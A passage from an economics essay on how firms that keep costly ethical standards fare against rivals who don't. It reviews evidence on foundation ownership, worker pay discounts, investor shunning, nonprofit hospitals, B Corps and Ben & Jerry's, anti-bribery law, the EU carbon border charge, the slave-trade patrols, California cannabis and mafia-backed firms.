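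It is also unclear how much profit the foundations give up. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed at least as well as others. A foundation's charter usually protects the company, whether or not it has a costly standard. The Danish evidence therefore shows that owners can be made very hard to buy out, but it gives little indication of which standards they would then accept lower profits to keep. Independence is also a constraint, because a foundation that refuses to dilute its ownership has to finance growth mostly from the company's profits.

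### Staff who accept lower pay

Comparisons of pay at nonprofit and for-profit employers give mixed results, partly because the two may attract workers of different ability. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, avoided this problem by running two experiments in online job markets with workers who did not know they were in a study.

In the first, 434 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for short tasks, stated the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job. The offer was then a random amount, and only people who had said they would accept that amount got the job, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Those who had first read about the employer's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, while the others asked for 15.8 cents. The difference of 11% to 12% was only weakly significant.

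Workers with perfect ratings responded more to the message. Without it, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium. But only about 23 workers with perfect ratings were in the group that saw no message, so this is weak evidence that good workers care most.

The second experiment used a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for larger freelance jobs. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average for the others. With only 79 applicants, a few high bids strongly affected the averages. When Burbano removed the most extreme bids and adjusted for the applicants' characteristics, the difference shrank to between $28 and $33. The message also promised excellent service to customers, which may have impressed applicants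 too.

Paying the clean mill's workers 12% less would save about $2 a tonne, two-thirds of the cost of the filter. But accepting two cents less for a minute's work is very different from accepting a sixth less for a career, and the mill would have to keep paying less while competitors tried to hire its best people. *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) found that a message about charitable giving also made freelancers more willing to do extra work, but those jobs were also short and online.

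The workers also had no way to check the messages. Mechanical Turk workers who took the charity program as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for lower pay, which suggests that many of them were thinking about how the employer would treat them. Long-term staff can find out whether such a message is true, so their discount is probably more secure than the Turk workers' if the firm keeps its standard, and easier to lose if the firm is caught breaking it.

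### Investors who stay away

Investors can favor a standard by accepting a lower return from firms that meet it or by refusing to own firms that don't. Suppose a tobacco company pays $8 a share every year. Investors who want an 8% return will pay $100 for a share. If many of them refuse to own it and the rest want 10%, the price drops to $80. The company then raises less money from each new share it issues, and buyers earn a higher return.

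Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The Price of Sin*, found this pattern in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Pension funds and other institutions accountable to the public owned less of these companies than mutual funds and hedge funds did. Between 1965 and 2006, the companies' shares returned about 3 percentage points a year more than those of comparable companies. That is about five times the 0.6-point discount that would pay for the clean mill's filter.

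The estimate may overstate the penalty for bad conduct. Hong and Kacperczyk noted that these companies also face a greater risk of lawsuits. Blitz and Fabozzi, in *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), found that the extra return disappeared once they accounted for the companies' high profitability and cautious investment, which tend to go with high returns in any industry. Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), estimated that shunning has too small an effect on the cost of capital to change what companies do, because plenty of other investors will buy the shares.

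Some investors knowingly accept lower returns. Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact Investing*, found that venture funds aiming for social benefits as well as profit earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary venture funds. They estimated that investors had been willing to give up 2.5 to 3.7 points. A concession of that size could cover substantial ethical costs, but such funds manage only a small share of the world's capital.

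Pressure from investors can also change who owns a polluting plant without reducing its pollution. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (2025), Duchin, Gao and Xu followed American industrial plants that were sold after their owners came under environmental pressure. The buyers were typically firms under less pressure, and many were already suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the sellers. Pollution at the plants did not fall after the sale. The sellers nevertheless talked more about sustainability on calls with investors, received better environmental and social ratings, and spent less on compliance.

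An investor who sells every share in polluting firms may see their portfolio get cleaner each year while the firms' plants emit as much as before. This is leakage through changes in ownership, and it can happen without any production moving abroad. To prevent it, an owner has to keep the plant and pay to clean it up, accepting a lower return on an asset that a less scrupulous buyer would value more.

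### Nonprofit hospitals beside for-profit rivals

American hospitals can be used to test whether owners with no claim on the profits behave differently under competition. More than half are private nonprofits, about a quarter are for-profit companies, and governments run the rest. If Dewatripont and Tirole's model of a race to the ethical bottom among suppliers is right, nonprofits facing intense competition should behave like their for-profit rivals.

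*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) studied a California program that began in 1990 and paid extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Private hospitals responded by attracting the most profitable of these patients, who had previously gone to public hospitals. Nonprofits did this as readily as for-profit hospitals and mostly added the money to their financial reserves. Duggan found no sign that the spending improved poor patients' health.

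In a second paper, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002), Duggan found that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded much more strongly to the new payments than nonprofits in areas with few. Differences in their finances did not explain this, and he concluded that nonprofits imitate for-profit hospitals when they compete with them.

Horwitz and Nichols (2009), in *Hospital Ownership and Medical Services*, found that where for-profit hospitals had a larger share of the market, nonprofits were more likely to offer services that usually make money, such as open-heart surgery, and less likely to offer services that usually lose money, such as emergency psychiatric care. The nonprofits' operating margins, however, did not depend on how many for-profit rivals they had.

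If nonprofits dropped unprofitable services to protect their finances, we would expect their margins to stay steady, and this would fit Dewatripont and Tirole's account. Horwitz and Nichols thought their results fitted better with hospitals that try to treat as many patients as possible. For-profit chains may also choose to operate where profitable services are already in demand. Duggan's evidence is stronger on this point because he measured how hospitals reacted to the same change in payments.

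So nonprofits become more like their rivals, as the model predicts, but *Hospital Service Offerings Still Differ Substantially by Ownership Type* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2022) found that differences in services had persisted. Hospital competition may be too mild to remove them, since a patient with chest pain goes to the nearest emergency room. Hospitals also differ from the model's example of corrupt officials, because patients don't gain when a hospital closes its psychiatric ward. The people who needed the ward lose, and hospitals often have little reason to compete for them.

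### B Corps and benefit corporations

For-profit companies can also commit themselves to a mission through certification or their legal form. A *B Corp* is a company certified by B Lab, an American nonprofit. Until B Lab replaced its scoring system in 2025, a company needed at least 80 out of 200 points for certification, on an assessment of how it treated its workers, customers, suppliers and the environment. A *benefit corporation* is a company whose legal form requires its directors to weigh the public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Maryland first offered this form in 2010. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm use Delaware's version.

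B Lab has claimed that B Corps were 63% more likely than businesses of similar size to survive the recession after 2008. The comparison has the same problem as the Danish one. B Lab certifies only companies that have operated for at least a year, and a company about to fail is unlikely to spend months on an assessment. Certified companies that run short of money may also let their certification lapse, so their later failures don't count against B Corps.

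Studies disagree about how B Corp certification affects growth. Parker, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of B Lab Certification on Firm Growth*, found that certification slowed North American companies' growth in the short run, especially if they were small or young. Paelman, Van Cauwenberge and Vander Bauwhede (2020), in *Effect of B Corp Certification on Short-Term Growth*, found faster sales growth among certified European companies. Both studies compared certified companies with similar uncertified ones, but a company may seek certification because it is about to expand or has hired an ambitious manager, which its accounts would not show. A fair test of survival would follow every applicant from the day it applied, including those that later gave up.

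A test of whether mission-driven firms survive would have to count whether they keep their certification as well as whether they stay in business. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a B Corp in 2012 and sold shares to the public in 2015. In 2017 activist investors demanded lower costs, and the board replaced the chief executive and cut staff. Etsy gave up its certification later that year, because keeping it would have required the company to become a benefit corporation. The company then grew quickly.

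The legal form is easier to keep than the certification, but it is a weak constraint. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public benefit, and a majority of them can vote to convert the firm into an ordinary corporation. The form protects directors who want to spend money on the mission from shareholders who object, as long as most shareholders agree with the directors.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever and Magnum

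Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for mixing business with political activism. Unilever, the British consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 for $326 million (Magic Baltimore, *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*). A group that included Cohen had tried to take the company private instead. *The Truth About Ben and Jerry's* (Page and Katz, 2012) argues that the company had strong legal defenses and could have refused Unilever's offer, although people often cite the sale as proof that directors must accept the highest bid.

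Unusually, the founders got Unilever to agree that Ben & Jerry's would keep an independent board responsible for its social mission and the integrity of the brand, even though Unilever would own the shares. The arrangement lasted two decades without a public break. Keeping the promise probably cost Unilever little, because much of the mission was also good marketing to customers who liked the brand's politics and paid premium prices.

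That changed in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states responded by selling or restricting their investments in Unilever, so one brand's decision now imposed a cost on the whole group. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli rights to a local company that continued the West Bank sales, and Ben & Jerry's sued and settled. In 2024 it sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements on Gaza. It later added that Unilever had suppressed planned criticism of President Trump and removed a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned.

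Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, keeping 19.9% of the shares (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Anuradha Mittal, who had chaired Ben & Jerry's independent board, lost her seat the same month. By 1 January 2026 only the chief executive and a director appointed by Unilever remained on the board, Magic Baltimore reports. Magnum said the others had become ineligible, some because of term limits and others because of alleged misconduct. Mittal sued the companies for defamation. Magnum called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

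The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company had funded since 1985, also lost its funding and its office. In July 2026 it announced that it would suspend operations on 31 December unless it won in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Magnum had said in March that it was still committed to funding the foundation.

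On 21 August a federal judge in New York dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports. He ruled that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation the right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board. He did not decide whether Magnum had broken the promises made in 2000. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims over missed payments go ahead.

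Under the Bangladesh Accord, unions could take a brand to arbitration themselves. At Ben & Jerry's, the people responsible for the mission had little power to enforce it against the owner. A Danish foundation holds the company's shares and fills the board seats itself, so it doesn't need to sue over them.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and said it planned to replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. Cohen has also threatened a boycott of all Magnum's products. No boycott is visible in the group's results, but these combine all its brands and include a hot European summer, which could hide its effect. Sales grew 9.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and also rose in the United States, according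 to LBC's *Hot summer helps Magnum scoop surge in sales*.

In October the founders said they were exploring a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*). Magnum replied that the brand was thriving and not for sale, and that separation would raise its costs and leave less money for the social mission. At the start of December, Jochanan Senf was running the company while Cohen campaigned against its owner (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*).

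Employees might well accept a lower return than Magnum's shareholders. But employee ownership plans usually borrow the purchase price and repay it from the company's profits, and Magnum has no reason to sell for less than the brand is worth to an owner without a mission. The new owners would have to pay the full price before they had anything to spend on activism.

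## When governments impose the same cost on rivals

An owner who gives up profit to meet a standard has to keep doing so for as long as her rivals ignore it, but a government can relieve her by making them meet it too. When only the clean mill had a filter and buyers were very sensitive to price, it sold about 5% of the steel and earned about $470 above its unit costs. If the dirty mill also has to install the filter, which costs $3 a tonne, both mills charge $113 a tonne and each makes half the sales. If the higher price reduces total steel purchases by 1.4%, the clean mill earns about $4,930, compared with $5,000 if neither mill had a filter.

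Imposing the same cost on both mills is simple when they are in one country, as the Fair Labor Standards Act showed. When the rival is abroad, a government can negotiate a treaty, impose a charge on the rival's goods at the border, or coerce the rival directly. Governments have tried all three, and each took decades.

### Bribery: one country's law

A shared rule against bribery can benefit a builder who already refuses to bribe. Suppose five equally good builders want a $100 million contract and the official in charge expects a 10% bribe. If four will pay and one won't, the honest builder has no chance. If none of them can pay, each has a one-in-five chance and the winner keeps the $10 million. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) describes an economic model by Beck and Maher that distinguishes a uniform rule like this from a discriminatory one that binds only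 some bribe payers. A discriminatory rule drives away the firms it covers and, if enough other firms remain, hardly reduces bribery.

In 1977, after more than 400 American companies had admitted to questionable payments, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials and required listed companies to keep accounts that would reveal such payments. Most foreign competitors of American companies faced no such law. France, Germany, Belgium and several other countries even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes, according to *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (D'Souza, 2009).

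The best-known estimate of the damage is *Forbidden Payment* (1995), by the economist James Hines, which examined American firms' investment, aircraft exports, joint ventures and use of capital relative to labor in countries where bribery was common. All four fell sharply after 1977. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important, which is what the model predicts.

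Other economists, including John Graham in 1984 and Shang-Jin Wei in 2000, found no statistically significant effect. D'Souza also criticizes the early studies for using crude measures of corruption and often failing to account for global shocks such as the oil crises of the 1970s, which upset trade with many of the same countries. Enforcement was rare. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) counts only 52 actions by the end of 2000, or about two a year. Firms may have obeyed the law anyway, since executives might avoid even a small risk of prison, but the low number is reason to doubt that the law caused the whole decline.

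American companies spent about a decade asking for a weaker law and got little. In *Easier Done Than Said*, Gutterman attributes this to bribery being hard to defend in public. After large companies gave up on repeal, they began lobbying for other countries to adopt the same ban.

### The convention and its enforcement

Germany, France, Japan and Britain resisted because they feared losing exports if they ratified early. The compromise was a convention that would take effect only when five of the ten largest OECD exporters, representing at least 60% of exports, had ratified it, so that no country would have to move alone. The OECD countries signed the convention in December 1997, and it came into force in February 1999.

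D'Souza compared exports to more and less corrupt countries before and after each exporter adopted the ban. Exports to a country about as corrupt as Croatia fell by 5.6% relative to exports to one about as corrupt as Italy. The decline was 13.1% for standardized goods and 3.3% for specialized ones, probably in part because a corrupt official can more easily find another supplier of standardized goods who will pay bribes. The convention covered countries with over 75% of the world's exports, but signatories were still at a disadvantage against the rest. Some of the decline may also have come from honest firms that thought corrupt markets were no longer worth the legal risk.

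Signing the convention didn't oblige governments to prosecute energetically. They review each other's laws through an OECD working group, and reported prosecutions rose from 50 in 2005 to 351 in 2008 in the countries examined by Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. But in 2022 Transparency International rated only two countries, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers.

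For some years American prosecutors partly offset this by pursuing foreign firms too. A foreign company can fall under the FCPA if it lists its shares in New York or does enough business in the United States. Christensen and colleagues count 53 successful prosecutions up to 2004, almost none against foreign firms. Over the next 15 years there were more than 300, over a third against foreign firms. The accounting rules helped, because a civil case under them doesn't require proof that anyone intended to pay a bribe.

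After this increase, investment from OECD countries in countries with a high risk of corruption fell by about 2.9%, and American firms did not cut back more than the others. Foreign companies within reach of American law reduced their capital spending in those countries by about 16% more than foreign companies beyond its reach. Some non-OECD countries that were already investing there invested more, but not enough to make up for the decline. So the American law seems to have gone most of the way from a discriminatory rule to a uniform one, at least among rich countries, though it still did not reach many companies in China and India.

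### What a stricter law did to British firms

Britain signed the OECD convention but had brought no foreign bribery cases by 2008. It then passed the Bribery Act 2010, one of the world's strictest bribery laws, with unlimited fines and an offense of failing to prevent bribery. In *Bribes and Firm Value*, Zeume (2016) studied share prices around 25 March 2009, when the government published a draft of the Act that was harsher than investors expected.

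British firms with more subsidiaries in corrupt countries lost more value. One with six subsidiaries in Britain and one in Russia lost about 0.7% more than one with all seven at home. Foreign competitors in the same industries and countries gained about 0.5% if they had no British subsidiary and so escaped the law. Those based outside the OECD gained almost twice as much. In the following years, British firms' sales in non-OECD countries grew 12 percentage points more slowly than their foreign competitors' sales.

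The gain for rivals is the most informative result, because a general fear of recession would not have raised their value. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that bribes mainly enrich dishonest managers at the owners' expense, since the law should then have helped British shareholders. However, Kim, Rees and Sila (2020), in *Do Anti-Bribery Laws Reduce the Cost of Equity?*, found that after the act, investors required a lower return from British firms with high exposure to bribery, and those firms' internal controls improved. Such a firm can still be worth less if it wins fewer contracts.

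The penalties may be too low to make bribery unprofitable. *Foreign Bribery*, by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, studied all 143 American enforcement actions against listed companies for foreign bribery up to early 2013. On average, the projects that companies won by bribery were still profitable after the regulators' penalties, unless the company had also committed accounting fraud. Companies that bribed without being caught presumably did better.

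### The American pause

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions, and to rewrite its guidelines. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), he wrote that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness." American companies had made this complaint since the 1970s. It was more persuasive then, because hardly any foreign company faced a similar law, than in 2025, after the United States had spent two decades prosecuting foreign companies too.

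The pause ended in June 2025 with guidelines that favor cases involving drug cartels, national security, serious misconduct or harm to identifiable American companies. The last priority points prosecutors towards foreign firms that use bribery to take business from American companies. By then the department had closed half of its existing bribery cases (Nicodemus, 2025). It brought seven cases in 2025, two of them against companies. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) calls this the lowest level since the law firm began counting in 2010.

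Prosecutions nevertheless continued, although some commentators had predicted they would stop, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). In *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, McBride found one corporate case dated 2026 on the department's list. It was against the American company Scoular, whose customs brokers had paid Mexican officials more than $400,000. Individuals still face trial. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company pleaded guilty that month over bribes in Latin America. Europe has also become somewhat stricter, with a new EU directive on corruption and the first British settlement of its kind in several years, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

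American companies that pay bribes during the pause could still face charges under the next president, because the time limit for prosecuting a bribe is generally five years, longer than a presidential term.

### A charge at Europe's border

The European Union could not persuade most of its trading partners to price carbon as it does, so it decided to charge for the carbon emitted in making some of the goods it imports from them. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. A VoxEU column written before the EU adopted the charge describes its purpose as putting companies on an equal footing in the EU market, wherever they produce.

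The importer, rather than the foreign factory, pays the charge by buying certificates. Each certificate covers a tonne of carbon dioxide and costs about the same as a permit in the EU's carbon market. The importer needs enough certificates to cover the emissions from making the goods, less an allowance for the free permits that European factories still receive. The importer can also deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

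Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel at €600 a tonne, and that making each tonne released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EU's benchmark for that steel is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and a certificate costs €75.

- In 2026 European mills still get 97.5% of the benchmark free, or 1.365 tonnes for each tonne of steel. The importer owes certificates for the other 0.635 tonnes, which comes to 635 certificates or about €47,600. That is 8% of the price of the steel.
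- If the foreign mill has already paid €10,000 in carbon tax at home, the bill falls to about €37,600.
- By 2034 the free permits will have disappeared. The importer will owe 2,000 certificates, or €150,000, which is 25% of the price.

A European mill with the same emissions pays the same amount each year, but buys permits instead of certificates. The share of emissions that the charge covers rises only as fast as the number of free permits falls.

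The charge has applied to imports since January 2026, after two years in which importers only had to report emissions. Importers start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027 and must hand them in by the end of September. Companies that import less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year are exempt (with a separate rule for electricity and hydrogen). The exemption covers about nine in ten importers but only about 1% of the emissions.

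An importer can prove its supplier's emissions with data that an independent verifier has checked. Without such data it must use default values, which the European Commission deliberately sets high. This makes it expensive for a factory to withhold its data, which helps because a tonne of steel looks the same however a mill made it. The rule does less to stop a foreign company that owns a clean mill and a dirty one from sending the clean steel to Europe and selling the dirty steel elsewhere, without changing how it makes either.

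The charge also applies only to goods at an early stage of manufacture. The French car-door maker that moved part of its steel order to Turkey now owes the charge on that steel, but a Turkish competitor can press the doors itself and ship them to France without paying it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding about 180 products made largely of steel or aluminum from 2028. The VoxEU column had advised covering all the regulated industries. It also found that foreign-owned companies were better able than domestic ones to switch to suppliers outside the EU.

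The largest gap in the charge is exports. A European mill that sells steel in Brazil competes with mills that pay no carbon price, and the charge does not help it there. Its position is getting worse because it is losing its free permits on all its output, including exports. On the numbers above, its carbon cost would rise from about €48 a tonne in 2026 to €150 in 2034 unless it cut its emissions. The Commission has proposed a temporary fund to compensate some producers, partly because a full rebate on exports might break world trade rules.

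Trading partners have objected to the EU's carbon border charge, adapted to it, or both. Russia opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. India has long called the charge unfair, and the trade agreement it concluded with the EU in January 2026 included no exemption. In August 2025 the European Commission promised the United States that it would work on more flexibility. Importers can deduct any carbon price the factory has already paid, so a foreign government that prices carbon itself can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminum in 2025, and Turkey passed a law to create one. Both had other reasons to do this, so the charge can be only part of the reason. Britain plans its own border charge from January 2027 and has been negotiating to link its carbon market with the EU's.

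### The navy and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the main example of a government using force to impose the same cost on foreign rivals. Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807. After that, British planters in the West Indies could not import enslaved Africans, but competing sugar planters in Cuba and Brazil could.

Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 British lives were lost. Their total includes the naval patrols, the £20 million that Parliament paid to slave owners when it abolished slavery, lost trade and higher sugar prices. Much of the total depends on how much the colonies would have produced if the slave trade had continued, so it is less certain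 than the naval spending. But even half the total would be a very large sum for a country to bear for a standard that mainly benefited foreigners. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the policy to Protestant religious groups whose votes British governments needed, not to any commercial advantage.

During the Napoleonic Wars, the Royal Navy could stop foreign ships as an act of war. Peace ended that right, and in 1817 a British court ruled that the navy could not seize a French slave ship. Britain had to get permission from each country, and it often paid for it. It paid Portugal £300,000 under an 1815 treaty and Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty. In return, they banned the trade north of the equator and later let British patrols search their ships. Courts with judges from Britain and the ship's country decided whether to condemn a captured ship.

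Under the early treaties, a patrol could seize a ship only if it found enslaved people on board. A captain waiting off the African coast with shackles, water casks and planks for an extra deck was safe. Later treaties allowed seizure based on the equipment alone, and Spain accepted this in 1835. Slavers responded by changing flags, a form of leakage that required new papers but no change of route. Many switched to the Portuguese flag, and when Parliament authorized the navy to seize Portuguese ships in 1839, others turned to the American flag, because the United States refused to let British officers search its ships until 1862.

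Brazil had outlawed the slave trade but was still importing more than 50,000 Africans a year in the late 1840s. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and seized or burned slave ships. Brazil passed an effective law within months, and imports fell to a few thousand in 1851. Some Brazilian politicians also wanted the trade to end, so the warships may have affected when it ended more than whether it did. The trade to Cuba lasted until 1867. By then the British navy had captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, while roughly three million Africans had been shipped across the Atlantic since 1807.

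### Sugar without protection

Until the 1840s, a tariff protected the West Indian planters in Britain, their most important market. The duty was 63 shillings a hundredweight on foreign sugar and 24 on colonial sugar, which kept out almost all Cuban and Brazilian sugar. British shoppers therefore paid for part of the planters' cost disadvantage through higher prices.

In 1844 Parliament lowered the duty on foreign sugar only if free workers had grown it. Sugar from Java qualified, although the Dutch colonial government forced peasants there to grow it. In 1846 a new government that favored free trade and cheap food dropped the distinction. Its Sugar Duties Act cut the duty on all foreign sugar to 21 shillings and began reducing it to the colonial rate, which it reached in 1854. Britain was then buying slave-grown sugar from Cuba while its navy pursued the ships that carried slaves there.

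The price of West Indian sugar fell by about a third between 1846 and 1848. Merchant houses failed, and so did a bank in Barbados and another in Jamaica, though London's 1847 financial crisis was partly responsible. Cuba's sugar output roughly doubled between 1846 and 1860.

Not all the colonies declined. Jamaica's output had already halved before 1846, because many freed people left the estates to farm their own land, and it fell further afterwards. Output grew in Barbados, where freed people had to keep working on the estates because there was little spare land. Trinidad and British Guiana also expanded, by bringing in workers from India under contracts that usually lasted five years, with criminal penalties for leaving early. Some planters therefore survived by replacing slavery with a milder form of unfree labor. Mills that turn down their filters to stay open are likewise avoiding part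 of the cost.

### How long leveling took

| | Foreign bribery | Carbon | Slave trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started | United States, 1977 | European Union, 2005 | Britain, 1807 |
| Who resisted | Germany, France, Japan, Britain | India, Russia, United States | Portugal, Spain, Brazil, United States |
| How cheating came to light | Complaints from rivals, tax inspectors, company accounts | Verified emissions data, with high default values for those who have none | Naval searches |
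| Main tool | Treaty, then prosecution of foreign firms | Border charge | Paid treaties, then force |
| Time until rivals bore a cost | 22 years to the convention, about 28 to regular prosecutions | 22 years to the first payments, 29 to the full charge | 43 years for Brazil, 60 for Cuba |

A country with a large market or a large navy started each campaign. A small country with the same standard could not have threatened to keep foreign companies off its stock exchange or burned ships in a Brazilian harbor. The country that started the campaign also had to stay committed for longer than most governments last, and the American pause shows that it may not.

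Detection worked best where the evidence was physical or the firm being checked had to supply it. Neither party to a bribe wants to report it, so investigators depend on losing bidders and badly disguised invoices. Regulators enforcing the border charge don't need to catch anyone, because an importer without good data pays more.

The constrained firms could survive long waits for their rivals to face the same cost because they were spared the full cost themselves. American companies faced only about two FCPA cases a year until 2000, and European mills got most of their permits free. The sugar tariff protected West Indian planters, but Parliament began removing it in 1846, four years before Brazil closed its ports to slave ships and 21 years before the trade to Cuba ended.

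## When nobody stops the unconstrained rival

A government can impose a constrained firm's costs on its rivals, but it also gives the firm *protection* from theft, violence and fraud. Even where the dirty mill may legally run without a filter, its owner may not hijack the clean mill's trucks, burn its warehouse or sell dirty steel under its label. A government also provides *contract enforcement*, which lets customers, buyers and owners hold a firm to a promise about its standard.

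Protection from theft can matter more to the clean mill than the filter. If thieves take one tonne in every twenty it makes, the mill has to make 448 tonnes to deliver the 426 it sells in the market with relaxed buyers. The extra 22 tonnes cost about $2,300, so its earnings above unit costs fall from $4,260 to about $1,950, which doesn't cover its $2,000 overheads.

Most of the supports that come from customers, buyers and owners depend on contract enforcement. Unions could take a brand to arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord because a court in the brand's home country would enforce the result. A certifier's label is worth paying for only if the certifier can sue sellers who copy it. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had a promise about the company's mission, but a judge ruled that they had no right to sue over much of that promise. The effect of weak contract enforcement is hard to measure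 because a factory that nobody trusts to keep a promise never gets the order.

### Licensed cannabis in California

California voters legalized recreational cannabis in 2016, and licensed shops began selling it in 2018. Licensed businesses pay taxes and follow rules on product testing, labor and the environment, all of which unlicensed growers avoid. According to the Miami Herald, authorities are struggling to limit the environmental damage from thousands of illegal farms and their exploitation of off-the-books workers, who are often immigrants without legal status.

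California's licensed cannabis growers produced 1.4 million pounds in 2024 and unlicensed growers about 11.4 million, according to the California Department of Cannabis Control's *California Cannabis Market 2024 Report* (2025). Californians consumed about 3.8 million pounds, about 40% of it from the licensed market. That share was 33% in 2019 and has stayed near 40% since 2021. Most of the illegal crop leaves the state, according to MJBizDaily's *Legal California cannabis production increases by double digits, report says*, but licensed growers may not sell across state lines.

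Taxes alone create a large price gap. In 2024, the state charged a 15% excise tax on retail sales, and ordinary sales tax applied on top. On a $40 purchase, the excise tax adds $6, and a 9% sales tax on the total adds another $4.14, so the customer pays about $50. An unlicensed seller can charge $40 and earn the same. (The excise tax rose to 19% in July 2025, but legislators returned it to 15% that October.)

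Licensed growers, by contrast, can't charge more for obeying the law. The state's estimates imply an average wholesale price of about $720 a pound for licensed cannabis and $690 for unlicensed. Nobody records illegal prices reliably, so the two figures may be close partly because of how the state's consultants made the estimate. But the consultants also concluded that licensed growers effectively compete with unlicensed ones across the country, which would leave licensed growers little power over the price. Any tax or fee then comes out of their margin, and in some counties local taxes take 7% to 10% of a grower's revenue.

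Reducing licensed businesses' costs hasn't been enough for them to win the market. Until 2022, the state also taxed growers $161 per pound of flower, about a fifth of that year's average wholesale price. The licensed share of consumption hardly moved after the state suspended the tax. Economists working for the state found that the savings went mainly to consumers and to the businesses between them and the growers. Active cultivation licenses fell by 18% between late 2023 and late 2024, partly because growers merged their licenses into larger ones. The CCIA, a trade association for licensed businesses, called the state's account of the market misleadingly optimistic.

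Police and state agents destroy illegal crops, but the Department of Cannabis Control's analysis suggests that unlicensed production is about as large as it was before legalization. The department pays for its enforcement out of license fees, so more enforcement raises costs for licensed growers as well as unlicensed ones.

Customers' preference for buying legally helps licensed shops somewhat. In a poll reported in Cannabis Business Times' *86% of Californians Who Consume Cannabis Believe It Is Important to Shop Legally*, 88% of people who had used cannabis said they would buy it from a licensed retailer. That is more than twice the licensed share of consumption, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because heavy users count for more in the consumption figure. Some customers may be buying from unlicensed shops by mistake, because 42% of respondents found it hard to tell which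 shops had a license.

Licensed sellers also lacked many of the usual benefits of obeying the law. Cannabis was still illegal under federal law in 2024, so many banks refused to serve them, and federal tax rules stopped shops from deducting their rent and wages. California had to pass a law to make their contracts clearly valid in its own courts. Despite these disadvantages, licensed sellers supplied roughly two-fifths of the cannabis Californians consumed.

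### Firms with the mafia behind them

Unlicensed cannabis growers mostly compete by avoiding costs. A firm backed by organized crime can also threaten competitors, bribe officials and draw on criminal money that costs it little or nothing. *The Economic Effects of Mafia* (Mirenda, Mocetti and Rizzica, 2022) studies firms in central and northern Italy infiltrated by the 'ndrangheta, a mafia from Calabria in the south. Revenues rose sharply after infiltration, without a matching rise in labor and equipment.

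An earlier version, *The real effects of 'ndrangheta* (2019), puts the increase at about 24%. The economists flagged a firm when an owner or director had been born in Calabria and shared a surname with one of about 250 'ndrangheta families that investigators had found doing business in the area. They compared the change in the firm's revenues after that person arrived with the change at other firms in the same province and industry. Some of these owners and directors must have been innocent, but people with equally common surnames from two other southern regions had no effect on revenues when they joined a firm.

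Part of the extra revenue was probably fake, as when a restaurant launders drug money by reporting meals it never served. In industries that depend on public contracts, the economists thought the gains were more likely to reflect real advantages, such as those gained through threats and corrupt officials. The 'ndrangheta was more common in those industries and rarer in ones exposed to foreign competition, where intimidating local competitors helps less.

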